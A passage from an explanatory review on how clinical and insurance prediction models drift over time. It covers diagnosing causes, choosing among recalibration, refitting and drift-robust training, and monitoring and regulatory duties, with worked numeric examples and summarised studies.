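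The number of past emergency visits was the leading explanation for both covariate shift and concept shift. Singh and colleagues therefore suspected that the feature's definition had changed, and found that the two hospitals' data teams had extracted it differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift. The study compares hospitals rather than years, but an extraction error after a software change should produce the same pattern. However, the method keeps a feature as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so with few patients, many features that didn't contribute to the loss remain.

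*Validation is not enough*, the study of four Russian systems, also measured how closely changes in the calibration slope followed missing inputs, late data and the makeup of the patients. The standardized coefficients were −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs but only −0.03 to −0.06 for patient demographics. In the pooled analyses, the data problems explained 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, and changes in the makeup of the patients explained 5% to 7%.

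The paper presents these results as associations and does not claim to separate the effects of each cause. Each system had only 18 to 24 months of data, and a staff shortage could both delay data entry and change patients' care. Coarse demographic measures would also miss a change in how sick patients were. For insurance claims, the closest work is still the older scan by Ji and colleagues, which explained individual cases but did not estimate how much of the loss of accuracy came from each cause.

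### What the data cannot settle

Patient records alone cannot always show what caused a change, however many patients they cover. An analyst can describe an outbreak as one change, a rise in the disease's prevalence, P(Y), or as two changes, in which more people have symptoms and the same symptoms indicate a higher risk. Both descriptions fit the records exactly. The only reason to prefer the first is the medical knowledge that the disease causes the symptoms.

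*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines changes in what staff measure and when. These changes are especially hard to classify because they alter both the distribution of the recorded inputs, P(X), and the recorded relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* adds that a new coding standard can change the inputs and the definition of the outcome at once. An analyst who sees both kinds of shift therefore can't conclude that they had separate causes.

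Records from outside the model's data can often decide between explanations that the data leave open:

| Pattern in the data | Possible causes | Records that help decide |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory feature goes empty | The software renamed it, or doctors stopped ordering the test | Software change log, the laboratory's own test counts |
| A diagnosis becomes more common | More illness, a new code or fuller coding | Code calendar, payment notices, test results |
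| Deaths fall among similar patients | Better treatment, healthier patients or staff acting on scores | Treatment guidelines, drug orders, the date the alerts went live |
| The outcome becomes rarer | Fewer events, or events recorded elsewhere | Death registers, insurance claims |

These records are most useful when a change reached different groups on different dates. Independence Blue Cross, for example, stopped paying for consultations for its Medicare Advantage members well over a year before it did so for its commercial members. If consultation claims in each group fell in the month payment stopped for that group, a change in how often specialists saw patients would be a poor explanation. A change that took effect nationwide on a single date, such as the switch to ICD-10, doesn't allow this comparison.

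*A global log for medical AI* shows how an outside record can reveal a cause of lost accuracy that is missing from the hospital's data. The researchers logged 2.9 million predictions from a model that estimates whether patients at New York's Mount Sinai health system will miss their appointments, then matched the log to the US National Weather Service's archive. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from 0.646 on ordinary days.

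Hospitals can prepare to search for causes by documenting how their systems depend on each other. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, notes that drift tests alone often can't distinguish a software fault from a seasonal change. It describes a proposal by Leest and others to map the causal links between a model, its data systems and its surroundings, then use Shapley values to trace an alarm back through the map. This method depends on an accurate map, which people have to draw and keep up to date.

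Even an exact log of alarms and tests may not show whether the alarms prompted the tests. The global log also covers an intensive care model that warns of circulatory failure. Staff ordered a lactate test in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of similar periods without one. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or staff may have noticed on their own that the same patients were getting worse. A fair comparison would need similar patients for whom the model ran silently, so that staff could not respond to its alarms.

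## What repairs each kind of loss

Once a hospital knows why a model has lost accuracy, it can usually tell which repair to try. The repairs differ greatly in how much new outcome data they need.

| What changed | Repair | New outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing or arrives under another name, code or unit | Fix the data feed or the mapping | None |
| All risks are too high or too low (level drift) | Correct the intercept | Some |
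| The weights of some features are wrong (structural drift) | Refit the model | Many |
| Staff or software record the outcome differently | Redefine the label and relabel old records | None, if the records contain the underlying measurement |

### Broken inputs and changed labels

Recalibration can't replace a missing feature. After the diabetes codes changed at the invented hospital, the model lost that feature and gave all 1,000 patients a 10% risk of death, although the 200 with diabetes had a 20% risk. Correcting the intercept raises every prediction to 12%. This gives the correct total of 120 deaths, but the AUROC stays at 0.50 and no patient with diabetes reaches the 15% alert threshold. Mapping the new codes to the old feature restores both the ranking and the risks.

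The intercept correction also causes a new error if someone later fixes the mapping but forgets to remove the correction. The model then predicts a 23% risk for patients with diabetes and 12% for the others, for a total of 143 deaths when 120 occur.

Refitting can recover part of the loss by giving more weight to related features, such as blood sugar. It first needs enough records from the new system, as Boston's software switch showed.

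When an outcome label changes, analysts should also merge or relabel the records first, as with the two kidney formulas, and recalibrate the model only if an error remains.

### Correcting the level and the spread

*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* gives the standard formula for recalibration:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the old predicted risk and p′ is the corrected one. If the old model is perfectly calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. To correct level drift, statisticians fix b at 1 and estimate only a. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models*, which updates models for stroke patients, describes this as a regression that estimates one number to add to the old model's log-odds.

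In the first invented hospital, the model predicted 100 deaths, but a better treatment had reduced them to 70. The value of a that makes the totals match is −0.43:

1. A patient with an old risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Adding −0.43 gives −1.28, which is a risk of 21.8%.
2. A patient with an old risk of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. Adding −0.43 gives −3.37, a risk of 3.3%.
3. The 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk patients now have about 44 + 26 = 70 predicted deaths.

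The true risks are 21% and 3.5%, so adjusting one number corrects almost all of the error. Estimating both numbers gives a = −0.52 and b = 0.95, which reproduce the true risks exactly, but only because this model has two risk levels.

Recalibration gives the same new risk to all patients who had the same old one. Suppose a model predicted a 30% risk for 200 patients, and a new drug then cuts the risk to 10% for the 100 who have a particular disease. Recalibration gives all 200 a risk of about 20%. With an alert threshold of 25%, the hospital then flags none of them, not even the 100 whose risk is still 30%. Only refitting the model with a feature that identifies the disease can separate the two groups.

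### How refitting can make a model worse

Refitting needs many more outcomes than recalibration because it estimates more numbers. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this on American lung transplants. They fitted a model of death within a year on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated updating it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, and the model had 15 numbers to estimate.

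| Quarterly update | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept, on the latest quarter | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope, on the latest quarter | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Refit, on the latest quarter | 0.570 | 0.118 | 0.02 |
| Refit, on the latest eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

A calibration slope of 0.02 means the refitted models' predictions were far too extreme. There were only four deaths for each estimated parameter, so the weights mostly reflected chance differences between patients. Refitting on two years of data removed this problem but did no better than correcting the intercept.

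A statistical test can select the type of update, but the updated model can still perform poorly. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a test that compares the old model with increasingly complex updates, from a new intercept to a full refit, and selects the simplest version that fits adequately. When Schnellinger and colleagues applied such a test to single quarters of data, it selected a full refit in 5 of 12 updates, and the AUROC was only 0.575.

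Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how much new data each update needs. They fitted a score to American students' answers to 14 survey questions in 2015 and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the risk in three of the four. Refitting on 250 new students, of whom about 19 to 27 reported an attempt, lowered the AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, correcting the intercept on the same students gave better results than refitting.

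The intercept correction met the team's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. These numbers come from an anonymous survey about past attempts, so they are only a rough guide for hospitals. In the 2021 survey, the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it with small samples mainly added random error.

Refitting works much better when outcomes are plentiful. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. About 38 children were admitted each day, so one month provided nearly twenty times as many events as three months of lung transplants. By 2024, a model that had never been retrained had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.838 for one retrained every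 week. Recalibration could not have closed that gap because it does not change how a model ranks patients.

A hospital with too few recent outcomes can combine old and new data. Jenkins and colleagues describe a method for diseases in which survival is improving. It estimates the weights from all available years and the baseline risk from a recent period only. This keeps the weights stable and the baseline risk current, provided that the effects of the features have not changed much.

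### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

A hospital can update a model at fixed intervals or wait until monitoring detects a problem. Williams and colleagues tested retraining schedules by simulating five years of use. They added up each day's predicted risks to forecast how many beds the hospital would need. The average error was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 without retraining. The difference between weekly and monthly was not statistically significant. The study compared only retraining frequencies, so it can't show how much of the improvement a simple recalibration would have achieved.

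Hospitals know within hours whether a child is admitted, so monthly retraining is realistic. Simulations can be too optimistic when outcomes take longer to observe. For example, Schnellinger and colleagues used each quarter's one-year survival to update the model for the next quarter, but a live system would have had to wait another year for those outcomes.

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tested updating a model when its error passed a set limit. The model predicted whether patients hospitalized with COVID-19 at a New York health system would survive 28 days. Survival rose from 77% among the patients used to develop and first test the model to 89% among later patients. After every 500 new patients, a monitor checked the latest 2,000 and triggered an update if the average gap between predicted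 and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points.

Without updates, the average gap for later patients was 11.9 points. Survival had risen by almost exactly that amount, so most of the error was level drift. Correcting the intercept reduced the gap to 2.1 points, correcting the intercept and slope reduced it to 1.6, and re-estimating the weights reduced it to 1.4. In the same team's logistic regression, a method that adjusted the weights continuously left a gap of 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 after correcting the intercept and slope. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.76 for every version of that regression, updated or not.

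There is only weak evidence that updating a model after an alarm works better than updating it on a schedule. Tanner et al. (2024) found that proactive and reactive updating of a survival model both gave better results overall than leaving it unchanged. In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues report that updates after a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. They tested each shift on 1,000 hospital stays and retrained the model on the previous 60 days of data, because longer training made it lose patterns it had learned earlier. But they also report an implausibly large gain over the unchanged model, which makes their other comparisons less convincing.

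A sensible compromise is to check calibration on a schedule and update only when the error is large enough to affect decisions. Recalibration takes little work and can happen often, while a refit should wait until there are enough events and a separate group of recent patients to test it on. If staff have been acting on the model's alerts, the refitted model may also underestimate the risk for patients who did well only because staff intervened.

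Some models should stay fixed for a time. Jenkins and colleagues note that comparing hospitals requires judging them all by one standard. If a regulator recalibrated its model every year, the national ratio of observed to predicted deaths would return to 1 even if deaths had fallen by a third. Frequent updates can also confuse doctors, because a patient whose condition is unchanged may get a different risk estimate from one week to the next.

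### Training models to last

Some researchers try to avoid repairs by training models on patterns that stay the same over time. Guo and colleagues tested several such methods on the Boston intensive care records. One searched for features whose relationship with the outcome was the same in every period, and others made the model's internal summaries of patients similar across periods. Another gave extra weight to the period with the largest errors. They trained the models on data from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019.

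None of the methods consistently did better than ordinary training on all the earlier years, and the differences were slight. In most cases, tuning chose settings so weak that the methods' special adjustments had little effect, and stronger settings didn't help. Extending ordinary training from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, but still left it up to 0.071 below that of a model trained on 2017–2019.

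*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* reports better results with a method called ADAPT. The models predict whether a patient with a mental health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year of a visit. They use 103 features and records from Mass General Brigham for 2005 to 2021. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression for each past year and for the current year.
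2. Mix the weights of these models in different proportions, for example 70% from the current year and 30% from 2012. Keep only the mixtures that still predict well enough for a held-out group of current patients. The remaining mixtures represent plausible futures.
3. Choose the model whose worst result across these futures is as good as possible.

The method needs only the old models' weights, so a hospital doesn't have to keep or share old patient records. The researchers compared it with a model trained on pooled data from all years. They also tested TransGLM, which borrows from similar past years, and maximin, which guards against the worst case across all past years without checking which ones still fit.

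Aging here means the AUROC an old model has lost compared with a model trained in the test year, divided by the newer model's AUROC minus 0.5. If the newer model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%. The table gives the results at Mass General Brigham.

| Method | AUROC when new | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
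| Pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

A model trained only on the latest year had an AUROC of 0.763 when new and lost more than 17% after eight years. Maximin lost the least over eight years but had the lowest AUROC when new. By these averages, an eight-year-old ADAPT model would have an AUROC of roughly 0.79, close to that of a new pooled model. Among patients at Duke, ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years, again less than half as much as TransGLM. Maximin again lost the least over eight years.

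These are good results for such a simple method, but they cover only one outcome and one metric, the AUROC. The models used 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, so their raw predictions are not real-world risks, and a hospital would still have to calibrate them. The method also assumes that the future will resemble a mixture of past years. According to the paper, an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would require other measures.

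### Pretrained record models

Pretraining is another way to try to keep models accurate for longer. A foundation model is first trained on a general task, such as predicting which codes will appear in a patient's record the next day. A simple model then uses the foundation model's summary of each patient to predict a particular outcome. This should help if general patterns of illness and care change more slowly than the link between a single code and an outcome.

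A test on adult admissions to Stanford's hospital partly supports this idea. Researchers pretrained a model on patients from 2009 to 2012 and used it to predict deaths, long stays, readmissions and transfers to intensive care up to 2021. After five to nine years, its AUROC had fallen by 3% on average, compared with 7% for a simple model based on counts of codes. Pretraining helped most clearly with long stays and did not improve the ranking of patients by readmission risk. In the latest years, the risks of death and readmission predicted with pretraining were less well calibrated than the simple model's. A pretrained model may therefore need fewer refits but still need recalibration.

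Newer record models are more accurate, but there is little evidence about how their accuracy changes over time. Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025), in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, trained general language models to predict the next event in a patient's record. Their models had an AUROC 4.6% higher than specialized record models, but this does not show how they would perform on patients several years later. The models that moved from Toronto to Boston with a loss of 0.027 are indirect evidence that pretrained models can handle unfamiliar codes. A direct test would freeze a recent model and compare it every year with a simple model that the hospital recalibrates.

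### Early and late warnings

Guan and colleagues distinguish monitoring that uses outcomes from monitoring that doesn't. With outcomes, a hospital raises an alarm when

m(f; Dₜ) < m(f; D₀) − δ

Here m is a measure of accuracy such as the AUROC, f is the model, Dₜ is the recent data, D₀ is the data from the model's original test, and δ is the loss the hospital will tolerate. The hospital can check calibration in the same way by comparing predicted with observed events. These checks measure the loss directly, but they take time.

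Even when a hospital knows about deaths immediately, small numbers delay the detection of a model's errors. In the hospital where the model predicts 100 deaths a year and 70 occur, the gap grows by 2.5 deaths a month and takes about four months, on average, to exceed what chance would usually produce. An insurer has to wait for final claims, so it may not discover an error in its 2027 cost predictions until spring 2028, after it has already used the same model for 2028.

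Checks on the inputs can detect a problem within days. Guan and colleagues define an alarm as a difference between the old and new input distributions that exceeds a set threshold. But checking many features produces many false alarms. A weekly test of 48 features, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would raise about 25 alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Input checks also miss a fall in risk among patients with the same features.

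Subasri and colleagues reduce false alarms by running a single test on the model's outputs each day, using patients from the previous 14 days. At their threshold of 0.01, chance alone would still produce an alarm on about four days a year.

An empty column or a wrong unit is worth fixing immediately, because the repair doesn't depend on outcomes. Other alarms from input checks are a reason to investigate, and possibly to warn the staff who use the scores, as Kolla and colleagues recommend for deviations that could affect patients. Changes to the model's intercept or weights should wait until outcomes are known.

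The legal duty to monitor falls mainly on companies that sell models as medical devices. In the United States, they must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can also order follow-up studies of particular devices. No general federal rule requires retesting a model's accuracy at fixed intervals, and many models that hospitals build or insurers use to predict costs are not regulated as devices. Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Kolla and colleagues have called for regular audits of clinical risk models, similar to the surveillance of drugs. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor every device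 they sell, including software that predicts disease for medical purposes. The EU's AI Act will add monitoring duties for providers of high-risk AI systems and for the hospitals and insurers that use them. As of December 2026, these duties are due to begin in December 2027 for uses such as pricing health insurance and in August 2028 for AI in medical devices.
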